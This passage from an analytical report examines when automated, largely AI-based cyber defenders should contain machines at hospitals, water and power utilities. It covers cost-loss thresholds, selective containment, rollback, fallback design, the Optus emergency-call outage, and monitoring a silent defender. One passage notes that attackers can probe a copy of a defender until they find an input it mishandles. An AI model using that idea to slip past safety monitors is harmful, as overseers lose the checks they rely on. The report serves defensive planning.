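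Idaho National Laboratory's *CCE Phase 1-4 Reference Document* (2023) describes how operators can score particular events. The US government laboratory designed the method to rank cyberattacks by their consequences, but a defender's mistake can cause many of the same losses. In the document's example for electricity companies, an event gets 0, 1, 3 or 5 points on each of six criteria. The operator multiplies each score by that criterion's weight and adds the results, for a maximum of 70.

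| Criterion | Weight | What earns 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 3 | More than 1,500 megawatts of guaranteed demand goes unserved |
| Duration | 3 | Service takes five days or more to return |
| Breadth | 3 | The attack hits many scattered devices, and nobody knows when they will recover |
| Confidence in the restored system | 2 | The owner can restore it but doesn't trust the result |
| Safety | 2 | There is a definite risk, possibly including deaths |
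| Cost | 1 | The company may go bankrupt |

Under the confidence criterion, staff may have to rebuild a machine after a real attack before they trust it again. If the machine was isolated because of a false alarm, they can simply reconnect it once they are sure the alarm was false.

### One faulty update in 759 hospitals

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty update crashed Windows computers, is a natural test of how much the effects of one fault can vary. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* measured the disruption from outside the hospitals. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, the researchers probed hospitals' public-facing internet connections at regular intervals to see which services stopped responding. These included the standard connection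 points health systems use to exchange patient records.

Researchers found disruption to nearly 1,100 separate services at 759 US hospitals. More than a fifth of the outages involved services that patients or their carers use directly. Another 631 services, about 58 per cent, had no clinical role or could not be categorised.

Hospitals' own reports on the day were just as mixed. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike technology outage causing global disruption across industries* (2024) said that some had noticed little or nothing, while others were delaying or cancelling procedures or diverting patients. Some felt the effects indirectly because local emergency call centres were down, so a hospital could be disrupted even if none of its own computers had crashed.

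The study probably undercounted the affected services, because a probe from the internet can't detect a crashed bedside computer behind a hospital's firewall. Some of the services it counted may also have failed for unrelated reasons, and an unresponsive service didn't necessarily lead to a patient being injured, particularly where staff had a paper procedure ready. Even so, the same faulty file evidently interrupted both patient care and systems with no clinical role, so counting crashed machines would have been a poor way to estimate the harm.

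### When containment is worth its cost

Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding whether to act on an uncertain warning. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, credits it to a 1955 paper by Thompson and Brier, and Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, give a short derivation. Someone can take a precaution at cost C, or do nothing and lose L if the bad weather arrives. If its probability is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. The precaution is worthwhile when

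p × L > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ L

For an AI defender, C is the cost of containment, which the operator bears whether or not the attack is real. L is the loss that containment prevents if the attack is real. The 36 and 71 per cent thresholds in the Swedish cyber-range experiment came from the same rule.

The table applies it to two machines, with invented figures.

| | Office laptop | Hospital medication server |
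|---|---|---|
| Cost of containment (C) | $200 | $500,000 |
| Loss prevented if the attack is real (L) | $100,000 | $600,000 |
| Contain if the probability of attack exceeds | 0.2% | 83% |
| Average cost of containing at a probability of 50% | $200 | $500,000 |
| Average cost of doing nothing at a probability of 50% | $50,000 | $300,000 |

Isolating a hospital laptop keeps its owner from using it for an afternoon, while an intruder who kept control of it might reach the rest of the network. The hospital's medication server holds the prescriptions for every ward, so cutting it off sends nurses back to paper and delays doses, which is nearly as bad as what the attacker would do. If there is an even chance of an attack, the defender should isolate the laptop immediately but leave the server running while somebody investigates.

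A defender that is nearly always wrong can still be worth having on laptops. If only one in 100 isolations were correct, the 100 would cost $20,000 and prevent a loss of $100,000. This holds only while the isolations are scattered, because isolating 100 laptops in the same office on the same morning would cost far more than $20,000.

The probability in the rule is the chance that the activity is an attack, which can be much lower than the model's score. The contractor's login scored 0.93, but attacks are so rare that the chance of such a login being an attack could easily be 1 per cent. To use the rule, an operator needs to know how often similar verdicts on similar machines have been correct, which is hard to measure on critical assets.

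*Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling* (2000), an early analysis of intrusion detection, uses a cruder test. The defender responds whenever the suspected attack would do at least as much damage as the response would cost, however doubtful the alarm. For the medication server, that test would allow isolation on the slightest suspicion, because the $600,000 in damage from an attack exceeds the $500,000 cost of isolation. The paper later includes a penalty for false alarms in the defender's total costs, and it notes that interrupting a legitimate user can do as much damage as a denial-of-service attack.

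It also accounts for damage done before the response. If the attacker has already done a tenth of the damage to the medication server, containment can prevent only the remaining $540,000, and the threshold rises to 93 per cent. Once a fifth of the damage is done, containment costs more than it can save, and the defender should not isolate the server even if it is certain of the attack.

These results depend heavily on the estimate of L. According to *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a hospital that falls back on downtime procedures after a successful attack spends more than 24 days on them on average, at a cost of about $10 million. That is roughly $400,000 a day for a whole hospital, so the invented $500,000 for one server is somewhat high. If isolating the server would stop an attack of that size from spreading, L would be $10 million and the threshold only 5 per cent. A defender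 therefore has to estimate both how likely the attack is and how far it could spread from the server.

### Why criticality does not settle the question

The threshold depends on the ratio between L and C, and a more critical asset usually has a higher value of both. Criticality alone is therefore a poor guide to which machines a defender should need approval to act on. Suppose the hospital has a server that stores its backups. Nobody needs it most days, so isolating it for a few hours costs $1,000, but if ransomware destroyed the backups, the hospital would lose another $5 million. The threshold is 0.02 per cent, a tenth of the laptop's. This makes the backup server an excellent candidate for automatic isolation, while the medication server, which is also critical, is a very poor one.

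Microsoft's Defender responds more readily to suspicious behaviour on critical machines than elsewhere. Fenigshtein (2025) says in *Discover how automatic attack disruption protects critical assets while ensuring business continuity* that this is because such machines have less routine activity, so an alert on one is more likely to be genuine. This may not hold for the water company's pump servers, because so few attacks reach them. Fenigshtein reports that Defender stopped the attack several days earlier in 40 per cent of the incidents that triggered this approach, and that in another 40 per cent it acted on weak signals of attacks that it had previously missed. The vendor's figures are impressive, but they cover only the benefits because they don't include false alarms.

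A low threshold for automatic action makes most sense when the action is narrow. A domain controller is a server that checks passwords and manages accounts on a Windows network. The program ntdsutil can copy its database of accounts and scrambled passwords, which is useful both to an administrator making a backup and to a thief. Microsoft describes a case in which somebody remotely scheduled ntdsutil to run on a domain controller. Scheduling a task remotely and running ntdsutil can each be ordinary administration, but Defender can block the combination there if it is unusual in that network's history. If the block is a mistake, an administrator has to make the backup later. In another incident, Defender also disabled the administrator's account, which would have been much more disruptive if the verdict had been wrong.

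### Containing a domain controller without stopping it

Sometimes the defender can reduce C by choosing a milder form of containment. Domain controllers are the clearest example, because they are common targets but must stay reachable. Isolating one completely could stop staff throughout the organisation from logging in. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that intruders breach a domain controller in more than 78 per cent of human-operated attacks, and that in more than 35 per cent of cases the machine that spreads the ransomware is a domain controller.

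*Automatic attack disruption* (Sharon, 2025) announced a selective form of containment for such machines. When Defender flags a machine as being used by an attacker, it identifies the machine's role and applies a policy written for that role. The policy blocks only certain ports (numbered channels for different kinds of network traffic), and only in certain directions. Besides domain controllers, this containment also covers DNS servers, which translate names into internet addresses, and DHCP servers, which assign addresses to machines. Complete automatic isolation, as at QNET, remains limited to workstations. trackr.live's *Defender's Auto-Isolate Preview* (2026) interprets this limit as a judgement that cutting off a critical machine would do more harm than letting the attack continue briefly.

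Microsoft describes an attack on a small or medium-sized manufacturer by a group using Akira ransomware. Defender first contained one ordinary account after detecting widespread password theft. The attacker then obtained an administrator's password, logged in to the domain controller, tried to weaken the antivirus settings and created two new administrator accounts. When the attacker tried to run the ransomware on the domain controller, Defender contained the stolen account, one of the new accounts and the device the attacker was working from.

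The attacker logged in with the other new account and began encrypting machines over the network. Defender then contained that account and selectively contained the domain controller, which blocked the encryption on every targeted machine that ran Microsoft's software. Machines without the software did not have this protection.

The case shows the drawback of narrow actions, since each one left the attacker another way to continue. Selective containment is mainly meant to keep a domain controller working. Microsoft says it does, but does not report in its account of the case whether the manufacturer's staff could still log in during the block.

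Microsoft's accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. In its 2025 article, the company says that Defender disrupts ransomware only when it is more than 99.99 per cent confident of an attack, but it now describes a standard of 99 per cent precision for containment in general. Taken literally, the first figure means fewer than one mistake in 10,000 actions and the second means one in 100. The two figures may measure different things, but a gap that large would matter to a hospital deciding what to automate.

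The same idea could help the medication server, but Microsoft does not list that role, so the hospital would need to design its own policy. It might let the wards' computers reach the server but block the server's connections to the internet and to other servers. Suppose this costs $30,000 and prevents 80 per cent of the $600,000 loss. The threshold then falls from 83 per cent to about 6 per cent ($30,000 ÷ $480,000). With these figures, full isolation is never the best choice, because even if the attack were certain, selective containment would cost $150,000, including the loss it fails to prevent, compared with $500,000 for full isolation.

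Selective containment depends on accurate labels. trackr.live warns that the automation may treat a critical machine as an ordinary workstation if nobody has labelled it critical. This mistake is a particular risk for a small hospital whose medication software runs on an old desktop computer in a cupboard.

### Lives, cascades and hard limits

One objection to the C/L rule is that it assigns a numerical value to a patient's life. Palmer and Richardson accept that losses can include human suffering, but the rule works only if someone expresses that suffering as a number. *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling* notes that even the damage from an attack and the cost of a response may not be measurable in the same unit.

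Idaho National Laboratory's scoring method has the same difficulty. A blackout that affects a very large area for a few hours and hurts nobody gets 5 points for area, none for safety and 1 for each other criterion. Its weighted total is 24, or 34 per cent of the maximum. A small, brief outage that kills someone gets 5 points for safety and 1 for each other criterion. Its weighted total is 22, or 31 per cent, so it ranks below the blackout that hurt nobody. The laboratory tells operators to adjust the weights to their priorities, and raising the weight for safety from 2 to 3 reverses the order. The ranking therefore depends on a weight that two reasonable people could set differently.

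Cascades cause a different problem, because the harm from isolating one machine depends on the state of the others. Isolating one of two medication servers might do almost no harm while the other is running, but isolating the second an hour later would stop the service. A defender that uses a fixed estimate of harm for each server could judge both steps minor and cause a serious outage. Dependence between organisations is even harder to account for. Idaho National Laboratory gives the example of a gas-fired power station that relies on another company's pipeline, whose operator may not know how an interruption would affect the electricity supply.

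The rule is also designed to minimise average cost over many decisions, but an essential service may not survive a single very bad one. Carter discusses a more cautious strategy for people with too little money to absorb a run of losses, who should take precautions more often than the rule recommends. In a test on five-hour forecasts of cloud height at Seattle, the cautious strategy cost more, at 11.2 per cent of the losses that precautions could have prevented, compared with 10.3 per cent for the ordinary rule. For a defender, it is unclear which choice is cautious. Sheltering from a storm that never arrives is only a nuisance, but isolating a medication server can harm patients, and so can leaving it to an attacker.

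The best reply is to add hard limits and use the rule only within them. The hospital could forbid the defender from isolating the last working medication server, however likely an attack is. The water company could forbid it from blocking the link that carries a pump's emergency stop signal. Limits like these don't require anyone to price a life, and the first also prevents the two-server mistake. Operators can also give the defender different permissions for different assets. A feature Microsoft is trying out lets customers decide, before installing its software, which remote actions it may take on a critical machine. Nobody can change the settings afterward, so an intruder with an administrator's password can't loosen them.

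Hard limits don't entirely remove the trade-off. A ban on isolating the last medication server puts avoiding an outage above everything else, even if ransomware is spreading from that server to the intensive care unit. Such a ban is easier to defend when there is another way to contain the damage.

Steffenson, a manager at Idaho National Laboratory, argues in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it* that functions which cannot be allowed to fail should not depend entirely on digital defenses. Steffenson wants engineers to make it impossible for any computer to cause the worst failures. At the water company, a mechanical valve that opens when the pressure gets too high would do this. Neither an attacker nor a mistaken defender could switch it off over the network, so it would reduce both C and L. The essay gives no measurements, and a mechanical valve can't replace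 a medication record, but the argument is sound wherever a physical safeguard is available.

### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). Each level sets the required reliability of a safety function, such as shutting off a pump when the pressure gets too high. The table gives the limits for functions needed no more than once a year. For functions used more often, the standard limits the number of dangerous failures per hour instead.

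| Level | Chance that the function fails when needed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | Between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 |

Part 5 of the standard, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), gives example methods for choosing the level. The basic idea is to compare how often the danger arises with how often people could tolerate the accident. Suppose the pressure in a water main gets dangerously high once a year, and an automatic shutdown is the only protection. If a burst would flood an empty field, the company might tolerate one every 20 years. The shutdown could then fail one time in 20, which is SIL 1. If a burst could kill people, the company might tolerate only one in 2,000 years, which requires SIL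 3. The second shutdown must be a hundred times as reliable as the first, even if the equipment they protect is identical.

An AI defender is not usually a safety function, but its mistakes can increase how often one is needed. If the defender wrongly isolated the pump controller five times a year, and the pressure rose dangerously each time, the shutdown would have to work six times a year instead of once. To keep the risk the same, its chance of failing each time would have to fall to one-sixth of what it was. The defender could do even more harm by cutting the connection between the pressure sensor and the shutdown valve.

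To earn a level under the standard, a system needs disciplined design and checking, an analysis of possible failures, and a minimum amount of redundancy, as well as a good test record. An operator could apply the same principle to an AI defender by requiring far more evidence before letting it act on a pump controller than before letting it isolate laptops.

### Three thousand trials without a failure

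Demanding a great deal of evidence is easier than obtaining it. Suppose the water company wants to be 95 per cent confident that its defender makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one in 1,000 incidents. If the true failure rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure would be 0.999ⁿ. The company needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

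0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

The company therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure would raise the requirement to about 4,700 trials. To show a failure rate below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

The trials also have to resemble real incidents, with the same mixture of attacks, maintenance and emergencies that the defender will face. If the company could stage ten such incidents a day on a replica network, 3,000 would take 300 days. Waiting for 3,000 real incidents would take 300 years at the earlier rate of ten verdicts a year on the pump servers.

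The calculation assumes that the defender stays the same. If the vendor retrained the model every month, the company could complete only about 300 trials on each version, enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Microsoft says it maintains the quality of its models by continuously revising and testing them rather than relying on a single fixed release. That is a sensible way to keep up with attackers, but it means customers run a version that is newer than much of its test record. Earlier results still provide some evidence if a revision is small, but how much is a matter of judgement, because a small change in a learned model can alter its decisions in unexpected cases.

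Attackers weaken the evidence further because they look for the one incident in 1,000 that the defender handles badly and then repeat it, whereas a worn valve fails at random. Suppose the defender passed its 3,000 trials and its true failure rate is one in 1,000. An attacker who tries 3,000 random variations of an attack on a copy of the defender has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that works, and a clever attacker would need fewer tries. Vendors can make the search harder by keeping parts of the model on their own servers and watching for repeated attempts, but anyone who can buy the product can still practise against it.

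## Fallback procedures when the defender fails

A defender that has passed 3,000 trials can still fail, so an essential service needs ways to keep running without it and to undo its actions. The evidence on fallbacks comes from Cloudflare's redesign of its network, an industrial standard, studies of hospitals and pilots, and an Australian telephone outage in which several fallbacks failed at once. None of it measures how well a service recovers from an AI defender's mistake.

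### Fail open, fail closed or fail stale

A defender that inspects traffic can fail in three ways. If it fails open, traffic passes unchecked. If it fails closed, traffic stops. If it fails stale, the last working configuration stays in use.

| Choice | Effect on security | Effect on the service |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Attacks pass until somebody repairs the defender | Users notice nothing |
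| Fail closed | No attack gets through | Everything that needs the connection stops |
| Fail stale | Familiar attacks stay blocked, but new ones may pass | Users notice little at first |

Failing stale is usually the best of the three, but it works only if the program is still running and has a good copy of its old configuration. It would not have helped the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed, because the program that read the configuration crashed too. Designers therefore need a second choice for when failing stale is impossible. They also need an alarm, since a defender could otherwise run on an old configuration for weeks without anybody noticing.

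Attackers have a reason to crash the defender whether it fails open or fails closed. Crashing a defender that fails open lets the attacker in, and crashing one that fails closed interrupts the service, which may be all the attacker wanted.

The best second choice can differ between two connections to the same machine. The table gives one reasonable set of choices for three services.

| | Fail open | Fail closed |
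|---|---|---|
| Public website | Pages that anyone may read | The page where staff log in to change the site |
| Hospital network | Links between the wards and the medication server | Links from the medication server to the internet |
| Pump controller | Links to the pump and its sensors | The link to the company's business network |

A pump controller can't control the pump safely without pressure readings, so a defender that fails should never block the link that carries them. Losing the link to the business network usually interrupts only reports and remote access. It is sensible for a defender there to fail closed, blocking all traffic, as long as the controller can run alone and somebody can reach it in person.

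### Cloudflare's redesign

Cloudflare had an outage in November 2025, when an oversized file crashed its bot filter, and another on 5 December. The second began when engineers quickly changed a security tool to protect customers from a flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected 28 per cent of the applications behind the company's network. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes the redesign that followed.

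Cloudflare already released new software in stages, first to its own employees' traffic and then to growing shares of its customers. But configuration changes, including the two that caused the outages, reached most of its servers within seconds. Cloudflare has now built a system called Snapstone that releases configuration changes gradually too. Each team decides in advance which measurements will show that a release has failed. If a release fails by those measurements, Snapstone automatically restores the previous version.

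The company also reviewed how each important module should fail. Modules now fail stale where possible, and otherwise fail open or closed depending on whether reduced service is better than none. If the bot filter gets a file it can't read, it should reject the file and keep using the old one. If there is no old file, it should let traffic through.

To fail open, a filter has to let traffic through and give it a score that customers' own rules will accept. In November 2025, Cloudflare's older proxy let traffic through but gave every visitor the score of a bot, so customers' rules against bots could still block real people. Cloudflare's December 2025 plan addresses this by calling for "a passable classification".

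Cloudflare also limited how many customers one fault can affect by splitting the system that runs customers' own programs into independent copies for different groups. Updates go first to the copy for free customers, and more slowly to the copies for the most critical groups. This release process ran more than 50 times in one seven-day period.

Cloudflare's engineers had also lost access to tools they needed, because the security products protecting those tools had failed with everything else. The company has since built backup ways to log in to 18 key services, and more than 200 people practised using them in a drill on 7 April 2026.

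The drill and the frequent staged releases are the best evidence that the redesign works. Cloudflare also says the November fault would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before the system caught it. This is plausible because the faulty file caused crashes almost at once, but the company does not report replaying the fault to test this claim.

Staging would have delayed the urgent December change. Cloudflare has decided that its configuration changes rarely need to arrive everywhere within seconds. That is probably right for a list of bot traits, but less certain for a rule that blocks an attack already under way.

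### Rollback in four steps

Rollback means undoing an automated action or update and restoring the previous state. Cloudflare's system does this for updates. An AI defender also needs it for actions such as disabling the water contractor's account, because that account stays disabled whether the defender later fails open, closed or stale. The steps come in this order:

1. Record the previous state. Before it disables the account, the defender saves the account's status and permissions in a place that it can't cut off. It also records the exact change it is making, so that it can reverse only that change. Restoring last night's copy of the whole directory would also reactivate the account of somebody the company dismissed this morning.
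2. Limit the action in time. The account might stay disabled for 30 minutes unless the defender finds new evidence or a person extends the block. The timer should run in the directory that enforces the block, so that it expires even if the defender has crashed.
3. Release the account. This can happen automatically if nothing else suspicious turns up. If somebody has confirmed an attack, a person should decide, because an intruder could simply wait for the timer to run out. The night shift also needs a way to release the account early that doesn't go through the defender.
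4. Check that the service works. The contractor logs in and starts the pump. An entry in the directory that reads "enabled" is not enough, because the defender may also have blocked the contractor's address or ended a connection that the pump software needs.

If the defender took several actions, it is usually safest to undo them in reverse order, testing after each one. This restores the settings but doesn't make up for what was missed in the meantime, such as a patient's dose that was due two hours earlier.

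The time all this takes matters as much as the number of mistakes. If harm builds up at a steady rate, then

expected harm per year = mistaken actions per year × harm per hour × hours until the service works again

Suppose a defender wrongly isolates a server four times a year, and each hour without the server costs $10,000. If restoring it takes five hours, the expected harm is 4 × 5 × $10,000, or $200,000 a year. If restoring it takes half an hour, the expected harm falls to $20,000 a year. A defender that made a tenth as many mistakes would reduce the harm by the same amount, but may be much harder to obtain.

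The five hours include the time spent noticing the mistake and deciding what to do. If nobody realises that the isolation was wrong for four and a half hours, even an instant rollback would prevent only a tenth of the harm.

Harm doesn't always build up steadily. At the water company, it stays near zero until the reservoir runs dry, but when emergency calls fail, it can begin with the first caller.

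### Essential functions and island mode

Under IEC 62443, the international standard for securing industrial control systems, security measures must not harm essential functions unless a risk assessment supports the exception. Part 3-3, published in 2013, defines essential functions as those needed to protect health, safety and the environment and to keep the equipment available.

The standard applies this rule to specific cases. A system must not lock out accounts used for essential functions, even temporarily. Identity checks must not prevent a safety function from starting. Essential functions must continue if the protection at the network's boundary fails closed.

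If the contractor's account was needed to keep the pumps running, the hypothetical defender broke the first of these rules, however suspicious the login looked. But leaving the account open would be dangerous if someone had stolen the password. The company could avoid this choice by giving operators a separate account that works only from the control room. The defender could then disable remote accounts without stopping operators from running the pumps.

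The standard also provides for "island mode", in which a control system cuts off all communication across its boundary and keeps working. It defines four security levels, based on how capable an attacker the system must resist, and requires this capability at the top two. These levels are separate from the safety integrity levels. At the top two security levels, the system must also be able to fail closed at the boundary without interfering with safety functions.

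To run while cut off from outside networks, a waterworks needs its own version of everything it normally gets through them, which might include a list of accounts, an accurate clock, pump schedules and chemical dosing settings. It also needs people on site, because remote staff can no longer connect. An AI defender that sends data to its vendor for scoring would stop working or keep relying on outdated results. The surest way to find a forgotten dependency is to cut the link during a planned exercise, when staff are ready to reconnect it.

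Island mode also has limits. It stops an intruder from sending new commands from outside, but malicious software already in the plant can keep running, and most companies cannot stay disconnected permanently. Steffenson wants engineers to make it impossible for any computer to cause the worst failures. The aim is to limit the consequences of an attack while keeping useful connections, rather than to disconnect whole systems.

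Another provision requires that a controller be able to set its outputs to a state chosen in advance when an attack disrupts normal operation. It might switch a pump off, hold it at its last good speed or run it at a fixed speed. Holding the last speed resembles failing stale, but it can become dangerous quickly. A pump that was filling a tank may have to stop within an hour, whereas a list of malicious addresses would still be mostly right after that time.

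### Working by hand

If computers can't run a process safely, people have to run it manually. In December 2015 attackers remotely opened circuit breakers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the substations still had manual switches.

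At the water company, each pumping station would need somebody with a key, a working local switch, a pressure gauge that doesn't depend on the network, written instructions and a radio or telephone. Keeping one person at a station around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 35. Twelve stations would need 60 people. A company with 20 qualified operators could staff only four stations for more than a few days, so it should choose those four in advance.

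Hospitals have "downtime procedures" for working without electronic records. Staff need paper forms, a printed medication list for each patient, printed phone numbers, and people to carry orders and test results between departments. Many hospitals also keep a read-only copy of recent records on a few computers with their own printers. If the defender can isolate those computers along with the medication server, the hospital may lose the copy just when it needs it, so those computers belong on the list of machines the defender may not act on.

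These procedures work best for planned maintenance that lasts a few hours. After a successful attack, hospitals rely on them for more than three weeks on average, as noted earlier. By then the printed lists are long out of date, staff are tired, and the paper records they must later enter into the system have piled up. If 300 patients each generate 40 entries a day that each take a minute to type, every day of downtime adds 200 hours of work.

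*Implications of Electronic Health Record Downtime* (Larsen, Fong and colleagues, 2018) identified 76 reports that explicitly involved downtime among 80,381 reports of patient safety events. Nearly half of the 76 concerned laboratory orders and results. In 46 per cent, staff either had no downtime procedures or did not follow them. The reports show that staff don't always follow a procedure when one exists, but they can't be used to estimate how often procedures work, because people file them when something goes wrong.

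Skills also fade without practice, some faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand and read its instruments fairly well, despite seldom practising. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out the next step and recognising failed instruments.

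If the same holds at a waterworks, an operator who has relied on automation for years may remember how to close a valve but not which one to close first. Drills should therefore include diagnosis and decisions as well as turning valves. New staff need drills most, because a nurse who trained after the hospital went electronic, for example, may never have used a paper medication chart. Steffenson notes that companies tend to postpone spending on resilience because they can hardly measure its value until they need it, and drills are easy to postpone for the same reason.

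Staff who fall back to manual work may still be able to use some computer systems. An operator can also keep an older, rule-based system ready to take over from the AI, as official guidance advises.

### The Optus outage of September 2025

On 18 September 2025, firewall work at the Australian telephone company Optus stopped most emergency calls from part of its network for about 14 hours. People planned, approved and carried out every step without AI. The case is still useful because a precautionary isolation caused the outage, and an AI defender takes the same kind of action when it contains a device.

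Optus had asked its contractor Nokia to upgrade 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades went well, according to Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025), a software engineer's commentary on the independent review by Kerry Schott. (Triple Zero, or 000, is Australia's emergency number.) The sixteenth firewall was of a type that engineers did not normally isolate during an upgrade. An Optus engineer had doubts about the procedure and decided to isolate the firewall "to err on the side of caution". Isolating it safely required diverting its traffic first, but nobody did this.

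Reports from the trade publication CommsDay, reproduced by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society, describe several chances to catch the mistake. Nokia chose a procedure from 2022 that did not automatically include the diversion, and three reviewers missed the omission. Nokia also classified the work as having "no impact", so the work bypassed a deeper engineering review. Optus lost the emergency calls while the gateway behind the firewall was locked in preparation for the upgrade, which was not due until the following night.

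### Why the phones did not switch networks

Emergency calls had two fallbacks. A phone could try another route through Optus or move to another company's network, which Australians call "camping on". Of the 605 emergency callers affected, 150 got through, 84 by another Optus route and 66 on the Telstra or TPG networks. The other 455, or 75 per cent, did not. The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends* says the inquiry, which reported in September 2026, used the same totals.

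Ordinary calls recovered quickly because, after a first failure, the phone registered with a second gateway and stayed there. An emergency call needs a new registration each time, so every call met the locked gateway again and the phone had to find another route. EFTM's *Optus Triple Zero warning* (2025) quotes the review's laboratory findings. If an Apple phone got a proper refusal within 10 seconds, it tried a second address and connected. If it got no answer for 10 to 12 seconds, it searched for a 3G network, although Australia's operators had shut down 3G in 2024. Some phones then found another operator, but others kept searching for 3G. Samsung phones behaved differently but also searched for 3G.

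Moving to another network could take 40 to 60 seconds, during which callers heard only silence. iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* reports that Schott thought few people in an emergency would wait that long. Anyone who hung up and dialled again restarted the search.

An earlier fix may have made this worse. Some Google Pixel phones had been unable to reconnect after a failed emergency call, so Optus cut the time its network would keep attempting a call from 600 seconds to 10, to make phones retry sooner. Other Australian networks allowed 150 to 600 seconds, and the review found no other significant difference in how Optus handled emergency calls. Optus has since restored the 600-second limit. The short timer probably contributed to the problem, but this has not been proven, because the laboratory work was preliminary and phones varied a great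 deal. Schott called for an urgent industry-wide investigation.

### Thirteen hours without a diagnosis

The first alert came shortly after midnight, within minutes of the gateway being locked, and a second followed about half an hour later. Nokia dismissed the first as a side effect of the planned work. Optus asked whether the second was related to the firewall, but nobody investigated further. Checks after the change showed more calls failing, and the engineers missed this too.

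Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which hid the failures in individual states. Telstra, which answers all emergency calls, saw nothing unusual either. It said 66 extra calls from Optus customers over 14 hours were too few to notice, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero Custodian Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) reports 14.6 million emergency calls in 2025. That is about 23,000 in an average 14 hours, so 455 missing callers would have reduced the national count by roughly 2 per cent.

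Five customers told Optus they could not reach emergency services, the first at 10:13 a.m. Call-centre staff were following a script about immediate danger and did not pass the reports on. Optus tested emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service contacted it at 1:31 p.m. At 2:20 p.m. it told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returned within minutes.

The rollback was therefore quick once somebody ordered it. Recognising the fault took almost all of the 14 hours. If the affected callers were spread evenly over that time, about 33 an hour failed to connect, so investigating the fault and restoring service within an hour could have spared more than 400 people.

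Even then Optus did not know how serious the outage had been. At 2:52 it told the government that the problem was fixed and had affected up to 10 calls, according to Chisholm's *Senate Estimates Opening Statement*, given on behalf of the department.

The reported number of deaths associated with the outage also changed. Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage* reports that the first count was four. Chisholm gave three, and Optus later settled on two. Coroners were still investigating in September 2026, so we do not yet know whether anyone died because a call failed. In July 2026 the telecommunications regulator took Optus to court, alleging that it breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions. ACMA (2026) does not explain how that figure relates to the 455 callers, though it may include repeated attempts. The court has not yet ruled.

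### Carelessness or an untested fallback?

Schott counted at least ten mistakes and attributed them to carelessness and a failure to follow procedure. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers did follow the procedure they had chosen, which three colleagues had approved. The review doesn't explain why the older procedure seemed right to them or why the alerts looked harmless. The objection is persuasive because people who expect alerts during maintenance often dismiss real ones. Schott's criticism is stronger for the hours after customers began to call, when Optus had several clear reports that a test call would have confirmed.

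Testing the fallback with an emergency call from an ordinary phone through the locked gateway could have exposed the fault in minutes. The Department of Infrastructure's *Triple Zero service outage* (2025) reports that officials have since run a simulation with 130 participants and are considering mandatory network tests before upgrades. They are also working with the University of Technology Sydney to test how different phones make emergency calls.

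After a single call from a Samsung phone failed on 24 September 2025, the department's questions led Telstra to another hidden fault, in some older Samsung models. If the Telstra and Optus networks were both down, these phones might be unable to make emergency calls over Vodafone's network. About 49,000 of them could not be fixed with a software update, so the operators had to block them.

The Senate committee recommended mandatory roaming, which would let customers make ordinary calls and send texts on another company's network when their own fails. Labor senators doubted that this was the best way to improve access to emergency services. The Optus outage partly supports their doubts, because emergency callers were already allowed to use other networks and most of their phones failed to do so. Roaming might still help people reach a relative or a doctor, but it would need the same testing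 with real phones. A fallback is still needed. A Telstra outage on 8 July 2026 affected more than 600 emergency calls, according to Telecompaper's *Telstra faces multiple investigations after nationwide outage*.

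## Monitoring the defender and keeping people able to intervene

Optus took most of 14 hours to recognise that its emergency calls were failing. If an AI defender stopped detecting attacks, the failure could go unnoticed for much longer. The evidence on catching such failures comes from a power blackout, reliability engineering and tests of AI that sorts alerts. The evidence on human oversight comes mostly from studies of people who review alerts with an AI's help. None of this evidence measures how well staff at an essential service supervise a defender that acts alone.

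### Why nobody notices a dead detector

People usually notice a wrong block because it stops somebody from working. If a water company's defender locks out a contractor, he phones the control room. But a defender that stops receiving login records fails silently. It locks nobody out and raises no alerts, and its screen looks the same as on a quiet night.

It is harder to notice that a defender has gone silent if it raises few false alarms. If alerts arrive at random, about one gap in twenty lasts more than three times the average. For a defender that raises 1,000 alerts a day, that threshold is about four minutes, so an hour without an alert is a clear warning. For one that raises a single alert a week, the threshold is three weeks.

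Part of a defender can also fail without any visible sign. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) examined language models that look up records to decide whether an alert is a real attack. When a model retrieved no records, it dismissed a high share of real attacks, apparently treating missing data as a sign that nothing was wrong. The paper's own system never decided on an attack alert without retrieving at least one record, although about a quarter of its queries still returned nothing.

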